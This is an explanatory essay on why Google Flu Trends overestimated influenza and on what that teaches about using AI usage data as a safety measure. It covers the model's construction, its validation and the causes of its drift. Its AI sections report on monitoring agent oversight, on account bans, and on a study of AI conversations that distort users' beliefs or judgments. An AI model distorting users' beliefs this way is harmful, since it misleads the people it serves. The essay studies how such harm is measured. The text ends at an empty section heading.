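# Google Flu Trends and the use of AI usage data as a measure of safety

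## What was Google Flu Trends, and what is its counterpart in AI safety?

Google Flu Trends was a web service that used Google searches to estimate how much influenza was circulating. Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, launched it for the United States in November 2008. It eventually covered 29 countries, and Google closed it on 20 August 2015. *Algorithmic futures* (Duclos, 2019) follows its history from the first hopes to the shutdown.

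Google Flu Trends was one attempt to find out whether easily collected data about how people use a product can replace a slower and more direct measurement. Counting sick people takes doctors, forms and time, while Google already logs searches. If flu searches rise and fall with flu, the logs might be able to replace the count. Companies that run AI systems are now tempted to make the same substitution, because they hold records of how millions of people use their products and would like to learn from those records how often the systems cause harm or misbehave.

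A proxy is an easily observed quantity that stands in for one that is hard to observe. For Flu Trends, the proxy was the share of searches related to flu. Researchers fit and check a proxy against a more direct measurement, called the reference measure (or often ground truth), which here came from doctors' reports. A proxy can rise and fall correctly but still be wrong in level. For example, a bathroom scale that always shows double a person's weight tracks every gain and loss but gives the wrong weight. The scale has poor calibration, meaning that its readings don't agree in level with the reference measure. The distinction between tracking changes and getting the level right matters for Flu Trends because its estimates were too high almost every week from August 2011.

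### How doctors' reports reach the CDC

The official figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC's *Overview of Influenza Surveillance in the United States* describes how they were collected in the winter of 2008–09, when Flu Trends was new. About 2,400 health-care providers belonged to a volunteer network. Each week about 1,300 sites reported how many patients they had seen and how many had influenza-like illness (ILI), defined as a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or sore throat and no known cause other than flu. The CDC weighted the percentage of visits that were for ILI by state population and compared the national result with a baseline, which was 2.4% that season.

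The delay came from the reporting schedule. Each reporting week ran from Sunday to Saturday, sites sent their numbers by the following Tuesday afternoon, and the CDC posted its report that Friday. A doctor's visit therefore appeared in the public figures six to twelve days later, depending on the day of the week. The timetable has barely changed. For the 2025–26 season, the West Virginia Office of Epidemiology and Prevention Services still asked providers for the previous week's counts by noon on Tuesday.

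Google could tally searches every day and produce an estimate with a lag of about one day, which it hoped would give a head start of a week or two. Lyn Finelli, who headed surveillance in the CDC's influenza division, described the agency's plans for using the tool in CIDRAP News' *Google uses search data to estimate US flu activity* (2008). Staff would look at the site daily or several times a week, talk to Google about anything odd, and then alert state and local health departments. Duclos quotes Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, as saying in 2009 that many people believed the tool could save 10,000 to 30,000 lives a year.

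### From 50 million queries to one equation

Five Google employees and one CDC scientist built the model. They started with search logs from 2003 to 2008 and kept the 50 million most common queries in the United States, without filtering for medical content (Ginsberg, Mohebbi et al., 2009, *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*). They treated each exact string of words as a separate query, so "flu indications" and "indications of flu" counted as two. For each query, they divided the number of times people entered it in a given week and place by the total number of searches made there that week. The result, called the query fraction, corrects for growth in Google's traffic because it stays the same if searches of every kind double.

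Next they tested how well each query, on its own, predicted the ILI percentage in each of the CDC's nine surveillance regions. Fifty million queries in nine regions made 450 million models. Each region had 128 weeks of data, from September 2003 to March 2007. The team fitted each model to 96 of those weeks and compared its estimates with the CDC's figures for the other 32, doing this four times so that every week was held out once. They measured the match by correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two series move together. This gave each query 36 correlations, four for each region, which the team averaged into a single score after applying Fisher's Z-transformation, a standard rescaling. Using nine regions guarded against luck, because a random query is much less likely to match the ups and downs of nine places than of one.

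The team then had to choose how many queries to keep. They added up the fractions of the highest-scoring queries, tried sets of different sizes, and found that the top 45 together gave the best fit to held-out data. The procedure used no medical knowledge, yet all 45 had some connection with flu. Eleven concerned its complications, eight were about cold and flu remedies, and the rest covered symptoms, drugs and related illnesses. Of the next 55 queries, 19 had nothing to do with flu. Their topics included high school basketball, and the fit worsened steeply at number 81, "oscar nominations". Basketball and the Oscars follow the winter calendar, as flu does, and a query scored well if it rose and fell with the flu season, whether or not the people searching were ill. Stopping at 45 removed the obviously unrelated queries, but it could not show how much of the remaining signal came from sick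 people and how much came from people searching for other seasonal reasons.

With the 45 fractions summed into one number, the team fitted one last equation:

logit(P) = β0 + β1 × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits in a region that are for ILI in a given week. Q is the summed fraction of flu-related queries in the same region and week. The logit of a share is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), a common device for working with percentages, which cannot fall below zero or rise above 100. The intercept β0 sets the general level, the coefficient β1 sets how strongly the estimate responds to searching, and ε is the error, whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The team used all 128 weeks from all nine regions at once, 1,152 points, and so obtained a single pair of coefficients for the whole country. (In the version that *Nature* printed, Ginsberg and colleagues left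 out the intercept; the manuscript that Google posted includes it.)

Without the logarithms and the error term, the odds of a flu-like visit equal a constant times the odds of a flu-related search raised to the power β1. If β1 were 1, for example, doubling the odds of a flu search would double the odds of a flu visit, and an estimate of 2% would rise to just under 4%. The equation doesn't account for why people searched, so a healthy person who searches after watching an alarming news report adds as much to Q as a person with a fever. Because β0 and β1 are constants, the estimates stay at the right level only as long as a given amount of illness keeps producing the same amount of searching. Google did not check this from week to week. According to *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014), an account by one of the company's engineers, Google retrained the original model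 only once a year and gave it no CDC data during the flu season.

### The first validation and the authors' warnings

Over the weeks used for fitting, the model's estimates had a mean correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures, ranging from 0.80 to 0.96 across regions. The team then tested the model on 42 later weeks, between March 2007 and May 2008, which it had kept out of every earlier step. The mean correlation for those weeks was 0.97, and the lowest for any region was 0.92. The estimates for Utah had a correlation of 0.90 with the state's own figures over the same weeks. The team also sent preliminary estimates to the CDC every week during the 2007–08 season. On 3 March 2008, the model's estimates placed the peak for the mid-Atlantic states at week 8, with sharp declines afterward, and the CDC's data later confirmed this.

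Flu Trends did well in this out-of-sample test, but the test was narrow. The 42 weeks included one complete flu season and no pandemic. The nine regions went through that season together, so they were not nine independent trials. The correlation of 0.97 also didn't show whether the estimates were at the right level, because doubling every estimate would leave it unchanged. The result supported the claim that searches had moved with doctor visits in an ordinary year, but a user of the website might have taken it to mean more.

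Ginsberg and colleagues wrote that the system was "not designed to be a replacement for traditional surveillance networks" or for laboratory diagnosis, and that its data were most useful as a prompt to investigate further and collect direct measures of disease. They warned that in a pandemic, panic among healthy people could increase flu-related queries and exaggerate the estimates, and that the recall of a popular cold remedy could cause a false alert. An earlier draft of the paper, described by CIDRAP News, also cautioned that news coverage of Flu Trends might change how people searched. Google kept the list of queries secret because, Finelli explained, people could change their behaviour if they knew the terms.

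So Google Flu Trends was officially not meant to replace official flu tracking. In practice this was a little less clear, because Stefansen also recommended the service for countries that have no official tracking, where there is nothing to supplement or to check the proxy against.

### Doctors' reports are a proxy too

The figure of 0.97 describes agreement with doctors' reports of ILI, which is itself a proxy for influenza infection, since many other viruses also cause a fever and a cough. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) cites studies that tested ILI patients during the flu season and found influenza in 20% to 70% of them.

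To see how much this mattered, they compared both series with a third, the share of respiratory samples that tested positive for influenza in about 140 US laboratories. Over 166 weeks from 2003 to 2008, Flu Trends had a correlation of 0.94 with the CDC's ILI figures, as expected, because Google had fitted it to them. The correlation with the laboratory results was 0.85 for the ILI figures and 0.72 for Flu Trends. Flu Trends therefore shared 88% of its variance (the square of the correlation) with the ILI figures but only 51% with confirmed influenza.

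The weakest season was 2003–04, when the correlation between Flu Trends and laboratory results fell to 0.67. Flu came early and hard that winter, many children died, and the press paid close attention. Ortiz and colleagues suspect that people searched and went to the doctor differently, and that doctors ordered tests differently. Part of the gap was timing, since the correlation rises to 0.82 if one compares the searches with laboratory results from two weeks later. Google's launch post, *How we help track flu trends* (2008), nonetheless credits the "especially robust" data of 2003–04 with helping the engineers find more reliable search terms. Both assessments may be right. When many people look up flu, flu queries are easy to pick out, but they may be a poor guide to how many of the people searching are infected.

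The laboratories are not a perfect standard either. They test the samples that doctors happen to send, which Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge is a convenience sample. The definition of ILI has also since changed. According to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, in the 2021–22 season the agency stopped requiring that the illness have no known cause other than flu, so the figure now includes fever with a cough or sore throat from any respiratory infection. In Vermont Department of Health's *2025-26 Weekly Flu Activity Report* (2026), flu diagnoses stayed below ILI visits throughout the period of elevated activity, which suggests that other viruses accounted for some of the visits. Doctors' reports still have value as a reference measure, because they track the disease more directly than searches do and followed confirmed influenza better over those five years.

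### Three kinds of AI usage data

In AI, the counterpart of the search log is usage data, or deployment telemetry, which an AI service records as people use it. Developers count what users do, run software that flags suspicious activity, and have an AI model grade samples of conversations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published examples of all three. The alternative is direct safety measurement, which observes the harm or the behaviour itself. Experts might read a random sample of conversations, researchers might run a controlled trial, or investigators might confirm an incident. Like testing patients for influenza, this is slow and covers few cases.

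Claude Code is an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as running code. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used counts of such choices to study whether people still oversee an agent once they trust it. Newer users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in, rather than stopped overseeing it.

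That reading is plausible, but the counts are not enough to establish it. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. When the company had Claude sort the reasons for interruptions, 17% were because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive, and another 7% were because the user had received enough help to carry on alone. These users were not stopping dangerous actions. To measure oversight directly, someone would have to plant harmful steps in a controlled trial and count how many of them users stopped. The group being counted also changed, as the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work, which Anthropic calls an "imperfect proxy" for autonomy, became somewhat shorter from mid-January, and Anthropic suspects that the newcomers are part of the reason.

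**Automatic flags.** Here the safety question is how much people misuse the system. Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 on its Transparency Hub, a web page of enforcement figures (Anthropic, 2026). The number of bans also depends on how many people use the service, how sensitive the detection software is, and what the rules forbid, so these figures don't establish that misuse fell by a third and then grew sixteenfold. The grounds that Anthropic lists for 2026 include breaches of its terms of service and use from unsupported regions, neither of which necessarily harms anyone. Appeals offer some check on the flags, and users won 42,000 of 398,000. But the appeals amount to only about 3.5% of the bans, and people with a good case are presumably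 more likely to appeal, so the share of successful appeals can't be used as the error rate for all bans.

Some flags are much more direct evidence of harm than others. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation cases. Of these, 12,614 came from software that matched an uploaded file to the digital fingerprint of known abuse material, which is close to observing the offence itself. Another 2,018 came from a classifier, a model trained to recognise material that is not yet on any list, so those flags are estimates.

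**Graded samples.** The most ambitious use of such data is to have an AI model read conversations and label them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) asked whether talking to an AI assistant can leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that do not fit their own values. They used 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest for each type of distortion on a four-step scale from none to severe. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

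The grader, however, rated "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs, judgments or actions. It rated potential because a transcript seldom reveals a person's values or what they did afterwards. A label of "severe" therefore marks a conversation with symptoms of harm without confirming the harm, roughly as a diagnosis of influenza-like illness (ILI) records symptoms without confirming influenza.

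Sharma and colleagues checked the grader against human labels on an evaluation set, and over 95% of its ratings fell within one step of the human ones. This is a lenient test on a four-step scale. A grader that always answered "mild" would be within one step of every human rating except "severe". A stricter test would help, but it would still compare one reading of the transcript with another, because the human labellers had no more information than the model about what later happened to the user. The team also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user returning to say that a message drafted by the AI had been a mistake, and found some. They regard those counts as a likely lower bound, because people who regret acting on bad advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

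## How wrong were the flu estimates after 2011, and why?

Google Flu Trends greatly underestimated flu in spring 2009, before its later overestimates. About five months after the launch, a new strain of influenza, A/H1N1 or swine flu, spread from Mexico to the United States. Doctors' reports of influenza-like illness (ILI) jumped at a time of year when they normally fall, but Google's estimates stayed below the normal level for the season. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) measured the underestimate by calculating excess illness. For each week of the wave, they estimated what share of visits would be for ILI without an epidemic, subtracted that baseline from the actual share, and added up the differences. They did the same with Google's estimates and found only 3% of the excess in the CDC's data. In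 New York City, ILI peaked at 14.3% of emergency department visits, while the model's estimates for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), by a team from Google and the CDC, traced much of the error to the choice of queries. Searches about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, made up 48% of the search volume in the original model. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than the number of doctor visits would have predicted. Searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track doctors' reports.

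Google launched a rebuilt model on 24 September 2009. The method was much the same, but the data included the first months of the pandemic. The model used about 160 queries, four times as many as before, and only 11 of them came from the old model. Searches about complications now made up 17% of the search volume, and the share about flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69%.

Google also replaced the past estimates on its website with new ones from the rebuilt model. These captured 94% of the national excess illness of spring 2009, as expected, since Google had fitted the model to that period. After September 2009, the curve on the website showed a pandemic wave that Flu Trends had missed when it happened.

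The rebuilt model then did well for a while. In the autumn wave of 2009 its estimates had a correlation of 0.985 with the CDC's figures, although they captured only 74% of the excess illness. Cook and colleagues promised to update the model every year. According to Copeland, Romano and colleagues, in *Google Disease Trends*, the company's own account of the later failure, Google did not do so, because the 2009 model had performed well in the years that followed. (Stefansen's description of yearly retraining therefore doesn't fit the American model in this period.)

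From 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013, the estimates were higher than the CDC's figures in 100 of 108 weeks, as Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014). The worst weeks came in the middle of the 2012–13 season, an early and moderately severe one. Copeland and colleagues give these figures for the share of doctor visits that were for ILI:

| Week beginning | CDC | Flu Trends | Flu Trends ÷ CDC |
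|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 1.3 |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 1.9 |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 2.3 |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 2.3 |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 2.2 |

Google's estimates were wrong about timing as well as level. Doctor visits for flu-like illness peaked in the week before New Year, but the estimates kept rising for another three weeks. By Olson and colleagues' criteria, they also put the start of the season eight weeks too early, both in 2012–13 and in the winter before. An official relying on them would have expected the epidemic in early autumn and thought in mid-January that it was still growing.

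People outside Google noticed the overestimates while the 2012-13 season was still under way. Winstein (2013), in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*, plotted Google's estimates against the CDC's figures up to 26 January and found a gap of 6.3 percentage points in the worst week. Google later put that week's gap at 6.04 points, presumably because the CDC had revised its figure. Nature reported the problem in February 2013, when the estimates had been running high for about a year and a half.

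### Why the drift went unnoticed

Google judged its estimates by the difference in percentage points, which made large proportional errors look small when there was little flu. Up to the summer of 2012, the mean error was 0.30 points. The largest error in any week was 1.13 points, in the week of 1 January 2012, when Flu Trends estimated 2.86% and the CDC reported 1.74%. Flu was scarce that winter, and the estimate was about 64% too high. A year later there was more flu, and an estimate 134% too high missed by six points.

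Both measures of the error are valid. A hospital deciding how many beds to keep free needs the error in percentage points. The ratio is better for checking whether searches still correspond to the same amount of illness, because the Flu Trends equation is multiplicative. If people start making 50% more searches for every case of flu, the estimate rises by roughly the same proportion in a mild week as in a bad one. Measured as a ratio, the error of January 2012 was an early and fairly clear warning.

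Squared errors, another common measure, make the warning even harder to see. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) calculated the mean squared error by season for the nation and ten regions together. It was 0.55 in 2010–11, 0.35 in 2011–12 and 5.85 in 2012–13. By this measure, the error fell in the first winter of the long overestimate and gave no sign of the sharp rise in the next.

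Correlation also hid the problem, since it was high both when Flu Trends greatly overstated an epidemic and when it missed almost all of one. Olson and colleagues report an R², the square of the correlation, of 0.90 for the national estimates in 2012–13. That season, the estimates added up to 73.2 points of excess illness and the CDC's figures to 27.3, so Flu Trends overstated the epidemic 2.68 times. For the spring 2009 wave, R² was 0.91, although the original model captured only 3% of the excess illness.

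Cook and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 for the spring wave, which seems to contradict Olson's figure. The two results probably differ because the teams counted different weeks. Cook and colleagues started about a month earlier and left out two weeks around the beginning of May because of "tremendous media attention". Doctors' reports jumped in those same two weeks. A correlation over a few months that depends this much on two data points is a poor basis for any verdict on Flu Trends.

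Over longer periods R² did fall. For the original model, the national figure went from 0.91 in the weeks Google used for fitting to 0.64 in the weeks after. For the rebuilt model it went from 0.94 to 0.73. Smaller areas usually did worse, and in the Mid-Atlantic states the original model fell from 0.79 to 0.27. (New York City was an exception, since the rebuilt model followed the city better in live use than in the fitting period, 0.77 against 0.51.)

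The rebuilt model's national R² was above 0.73 in each of its four live seasons: 0.98 in 2009–10, 0.95 in 2010–11, 0.88 in 2011–12 and 0.90 in 2012–13. Its estimates followed the CDC's figures closely within each winter, but the relationship between the two changed from one winter to another. In 2012–13, each additional point of excess illness in the CDC's data went with 1.91 additional points in Google's estimates, a much steeper slope than in other seasons. Because the slope changed, the points from all four seasons don't lie close to a single line, and R² is lower when the seasons are combined. Checking the correlation one season at a time doesn't reveal this drift.

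Olson and colleagues knew about this weakness of correlation and recommended also measuring onset, peak and total intensity. They still described the estimates for the mild years after the pandemic as relatively accurate. Lazer and colleagues, who divided the error by the CDC's figure, saw the problems as beginning in one of those winters, 2011–12.

Kandula and Shaman think that critics have been too harsh. The CDC's first figure for any week is provisional because some doctors report late, but officials have to act on it. Kandula and Shaman therefore compared the errors of Flu Trends with those of the CDC's first releases, taking the final figures as correct. Outside 2012–13, the mean squared error of Flu Trends averaged 2.5 times that of the first releases, and in one region the two were almost equal. This is a respectable result for a system that Google meant as a supplement. The defence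 doesn't extend to 2012–13, when the mean squared error was 33 times that of the first releases. The 2.5-fold average also would not reveal a steady bias in one direction.

### Searches by the sick and searches by everyone else

To explain the overestimate, one has to know who was doing the extra searching. Priedhorsky, Osthus and colleagues (2017), in *Deceptiveness of internet data for disease surveillance*, split the number of searches for a query in a given week into parts:

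x = u + δ + ε

The total x is what the search company can count. The part u consists of searches that people make because they, or someone they know, are ill. Searches for other systematic reasons, such as news reports or the time of year, make up δ, and ε is random variation. The "deceptiveness" of a query is the share that does not come from illness:

g = (|δ| + |ε|) / (|u| + |δ| + |ε|)

Suppose that in a typical winter week sick people make 600 searches for some query, healthy people make 400, and random variation is negligible. The deceptiveness is then 0.4. A model fitted to such weeks can be quite accurate, because 1,000 searches correspond to a certain level of flu. Now suppose that alarming news leads healthy people to make 1,600 searches. The total rises to 2,200, and the estimate roughly doubles although nobody else has fallen ill. If instead the search engine starts showing a link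 that leads sick people to search twice as often, the total rises to 1,600 and the estimate goes up by about 60%, again with no more illness.

Priedhorsky and colleagues call a change in u "encoding drift" and a change in δ "sample bias drift". Researchers can't tell the two apart from the log, because it contains the same words no matter who typed them or why. This is why three quite different explanations of the flu error have not been ruled out.

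### Overfitting and seasonal queries

With 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points, some queries were bound to match the flu data by chance or because people searched for them more often in winter. Critics therefore suspected that the original model was partly detecting winter rather than flu.

The best evidence for this comes from spring 2009, when a model full of queries about winter chest complaints missed the pandemic, the first large wave of flu outside the usual season. Cook and colleagues replied that the original model had predicted a held-out season about as well as the seasons used to fit it, which suggested that Google was not overfitting. That check is good at catching queries that matched by pure chance, because they are unlikely to match again. But the held-out season was also an ordinary winter, so queries that follow the calendar would have passed the check.

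Cook and colleagues point out, as other possible reasons for the miss, that people may search with different words when they catch flu in summer, and that people with mild symptoms were quicker to see a doctor in the first weeks of the pandemic. In the second case, some of the gap came from a change in the doctors' reports against which the estimates were measured.

Overfitting is a weaker explanation for the errors after 2011. It usually shows up as soon as a model is applied to new data, and the rebuilt model got through two winters before the run of high estimates began. Its queries also looked more sensible, since 72% of them contained the word "flu", compared with 14% in the original model. Lazer and colleagues found that the errors varied with the season, but one would expect that from almost any cause, because an estimate that is always 50% too high misses by more percentage points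 in January than in July. Badly chosen queries make a model fragile, but something else has to change before its estimates go wrong.

Another weakness of Flu Trends was that its equation added all the queries into a single sum. If one query supplied a quarter of the searches and its popularity doubled, the sum rose by a quarter, the estimate rose with it, and no other query could correct the error. Copeland and colleagues accept that a change in the seasonal pattern of even one query could have a significant effect.

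Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, looked for such queries with the help of Google's Flu Trends team and the real search logs. They rebuilt a model of the Flu Trends type and examined 21 weeks from December 2011 to April 2012 when its estimates were much too high. For each query, they compared the estimate with what it would have been without that query. The most influential query was "rsv", which accounted for 24.5% of the signal on average. It stands for respiratory syncytial virus, a different infection from flu. "Flu symptoms" accounted for 17.5%, "benzonatate", a cough medicine, for 6.2%, and "symptoms of pneumonia" for 6%.

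They also tried the Elastic Net, a regression method that weights each query separately and sets most weights to zero. It gave no weight to any of the five most influential queries in the Flu Trends model. Its average error for 2011–12 was 9.8% of the CDC's figure, compared with 33.1% for Flu Trends.

This is the only analysis of individual queries during the overestimate that used Google's own logs, and it makes a strong case that unrelated illnesses could push the sum upward. But it is only indirect evidence of what went wrong on the website, because Lampos and colleagues refitted their model for every season and warn that its output may differ from the published estimates. In 2012–13, their version had an average error of only 9.5%, while the live service doubled the CDC's figures. So "rsv" may have inflated the live model's estimates in 2011–12, but nobody outside Google can tell whether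 that model included the query.

### News coverage that lasted a whole season

Copeland and colleagues at Google hypothesised that the estimates were wrong because heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 season made worried people search for flu. They had known since 2008 that news could do this, and the system had "spike detectors" that compared the latest number of searches for each flu query with the range expected from past variation and removed sharp increases as "inorganic". But Google had designed the detectors for bursts of 3 to 7 days, the usual length of a spike after a news story. In 2012–13 several flu queries stayed high for much of the season, and the detectors did not remove the increases.

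The weekly figures fit this account fairly well. Between the last week of December and the middle of January, doctor visits for flu-like illness fell by a quarter while Google's estimates rose by a third. Fear and news can keep growing after an epidemic has peaked, so people might well have searched more as fewer of them fell ill. New York's declaration of a public-health emergency, a popular detail that researchers mentioned to Nature, fits less well. The state made it on 12 January, at the end of a week in which Google's estimate was already 2.3 times the CDC's figure, so it may have kept searches high but can't have started the gap.

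Lazer and colleagues call the media explanation "tenuous", mainly because the estimate was already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, a year before the coverage that Google blamed. They add that the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu pandemic of 2009 probably attracted more coverage than the 2012–13 season, and that the 2009 model performed relatively well in both periods. Google's evidence was a chart of news volume and prediction error labelled 2004 to 2013, but the news series seems to begin only in 2010, after both earlier scares. Google did not publish the news data or explain how it had collected them.

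The objection about the date is convincing, so the 2012–13 coverage cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison with earlier scares is less convincing. Google had fitted the 2009 model to data that included the winter of 2005–06 and the first months of the pandemic, which partly explains why it performed well in those periods. Only the autumn of 2009 properly tested whether the model could stay accurate during heavy news coverage. It did, but there was also a great deal of real flu that autumn.

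Two later experiments by Google's engineers support different explanations. When Copeland and colleagues refitted the existing model to data through 2012, its estimate for the worst week fell from 10.56% to 8.21%. This suggests that a little over a third of the gap came from a relationship between searches and flu that was already out of date, and that the rest was new that winter, as the media account would predict. The version that Lampos and colleagues refitted had a much smaller error in the same season. If that result is right, the error depended on which queries the model contained, and the news did not make search data unreliable in general.

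Google then changed the model so that unusual news coverage would reduce the influence of certain queries, and adopted the Elastic Net. In the six weeks for which Lazer and colleagues had estimates from both versions, the new ones were about 12% lower. The new estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and their peak for the 2013–14 season was about 30% above the CDC's. The media explanation could still be right, since the correction may have been too weak. But Lazer and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether Google had found the cause or just lowered the estimates.

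### Google's changes to its own search engine

Lazer and colleagues favor the explanation that Google's repeated changes to its search engine caused at least part of the error. The company reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. Engineers made such changes to help users or to earn more from advertising, and had no reason to think about flu estimates. But when the search engine suggests a search, that affects how often people make it, and Flu Trends depended on how common each search was relative to all others.

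Lazer's team singled out two changes to Google's search engine. They report that in June 2011 Google began to suggest additional searches, including searches for treatments when people looked up flu. In February 2012 it began to suggest possible diagnoses when people looked up symptoms such as fever and cough. If people followed these suggestions, each case of illness would have produced more searches than before, and some healthy people would have followed them too. Priedhorsky and colleagues therefore treat search suggestions as a possible cause of both kinds of drift.

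Google's announcements support this only in part. The product manager who announced the June change described lists of related items for searches such as "greek philosophers" or "cruciferous vegetables", and lists of paintings for artists and cast members for films (Provine, 2011). The announcement doesn't mention flu, medicine or health. It is not evidence that people who searched for flu received suggestions about treatments, although the feature may have extended to illnesses, or Google may have made another change at about the same time.

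The February change is a better candidate. Zeiger (2012), Google's chief health strategist, announced in *Improving health searches, because your health matters* that a search for symptoms would often bring up a list of related conditions, with links for refining the search. Zeiger explained that people who searched for symptoms often went on to search for a condition. The list let them do this with one click, so it could easily have increased searches for flu. But the date is again a problem, because Google announced the feature on 13 February 2012, almost six months after the run of high estimates began and six weeks after the error of 64%. The feature therefore could not have started the drift, though it could have contributed to the failure of 2012–13.

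Lazer's team also had indirect evidence from Google Correlate, a public tool that found searches whose popularity matched a given series of numbers. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely followed the errors of Flu Trends. This could be expected if Google was steering people towards those searches, but also if the news was frightening them, because a healthy person with a sore throat who has read about a deadly flu season will look up the same things.

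Some comparisons could have separated the two explanations. Provine wrote that the new suggestions appeared only in English on google.com, and Flu Trends covered many countries where people used other versions of the site. If the suggestions caused the drift, the estimates should have drifted in the United States and not in those countries, at least until the feature reached them. Google could have tested this more directly by counting how many flu searches came from clicks on a suggested link and how many people typed themselves. Neither Copeland and colleagues nor Lampos and colleagues report such a count.

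### Manipulation, and the query that a newspaper printed

Lazer's team borrowed two terms from security exercises, in which a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it. In "blue team" dynamics, the operator of a service changes the data by changing the service. In "red team" dynamics, the people being measured change their behaviour to get the result they want. They have more to gain from this when more people rely on the measure. Political campaigns and companies, for example, have used various tricks to make a candidate or product trend on Twitter, because journalists treat trends as a sign of public opinion.

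Product changes and manipulation call for different precautions. An operator knows when it has changed its product, so it can record the changes and check the estimates after each one. Manipulators hide what they do and adapt when someone blocks one method. Lazer's team saw no sign that anyone had manipulated Flu Trends, and it's hard to see who would have profited from making it report a false epidemic.

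A measure can go wrong in a similar way just because people learn about it, without anyone trying to manipulate it. When Flu Trends launched in November 2008, The New York Times printed one of the queries that the model used. Copeland and colleagues recall that traffic on that query rose immediately, though they don't give the size of the increase. The readers who typed it in were presumably just curious, but the model counted each of their searches as a sign of flu.

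Google kept the rest of the query list secret to prevent this. The precaution was reasonable, but once the estimates went wrong, Olson and colleagues found it difficult to identify the causes or recommend improvements without knowing the queries. Lazer and colleagues thought the few examples Google had published were misleading, and Google Correlate returned none of them. They also found that a file of past estimates labelled as the 2009 model contained the results of the 2008 model. They worked this out from an old copy of the website saved in the Internet Archive, after failing to get an answer from Google.

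The size of the error is well established, but its causes remain uncertain. The drift began in August 2011, before the symptom feature of February 2012 and the news coverage of 2012–13, so neither can have started it. Unrelated queries such as "rsv" may account for the error in the first winter, and news coverage for a good part of it in the second. Changes to the search engine may have added to both. How much each contributed is unknown, because outsiders never had the query list or the logs, and Google, which had both, published its investigation of only some of the possible causes.

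## Would regular checks against doctors' reports have prevented the error?

The CDC published its figures throughout the two years when Flu Trends overestimated flu, so Google could have measured the error every week and corrected for it without finding out why people were searching more. Several teams later reran those seasons with such corrections. Their results suggest that weekly checks would have removed most of the 2012–13 error, but that refitting the model once a year would have left much of it.

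### The persistence forecast

The simplest way to estimate this week's flu is to repeat the last figure the CDC published, which forecasters call a persistence, naive or random-walk forecast. It needs no search data and almost no arithmetic, so it is the right minimum test for Flu Trends and for other proxies, including AI misbehaviour rates predicted from past traffic. Google's estimates were meant for people waiting for the next CDC report, who already had the previous one. If Google's estimate was less accurate than the previous CDC figure, they were better off using the CDC figure.

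Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, explains why this test is harder to pass than it looks. Suppose the average level of a series jumps unexpectedly from µ to µ*. A model fitted to the old data keeps missing by about µ* − µ until someone refits it. The persistence forecast misses by that much once and then starts from the new level. But it also carries over whatever was accidental about the last figure, and it is always late. Castle warns that it fails when an epidemic grows exponentially. If flu doubles every week, last week's figure is half the right answer, and the figure from two weeks ago is a quarter of it.

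The CDC reports on Fridays, so until Friday its newest figure describes the week before last, and after that it describes last week. Researchers have tested Flu Trends with lags of one and two weeks, and the one-week lag is the harder test.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) used the one-week lag in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, calling it the "recency heuristic". Its mean absolute error from March 2007 to August 2015 was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Flu Trends. When they used the CDC's provisional first reports, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. They see this as evidence that simple rules can beat big data. Castle thinks that the rule did well because it adapts quickly, and that a complex model could adapt too. One of Katsikopoulos's results supports Castle, since repeating the figure from a year earlier is just as simple a rule but had an error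 of 0.73.

An average over eight years doesn't show when Flu Trends fell behind. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) compares its mean absolute error in each season with that of the persistence forecast, again with a one-week lag. Flu Trends' error was 1.26 times as large in 2010–11, 3.28 times in 2011–12 and 5.03 times in 2012–13. So it was already less accurate than the persistence forecast in 2010–11, when its correlation with the CDC's figures was excellent. In 2011–12 its average error was only about 0.44 points, but repeating the previous week's figure would have given an average error of 0.135. If Google had made this comparison routinely, it would have had a clear warning by spring 2012, months before the estimates reached double the CDC's figures.

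### Correcting new estimates with old errors

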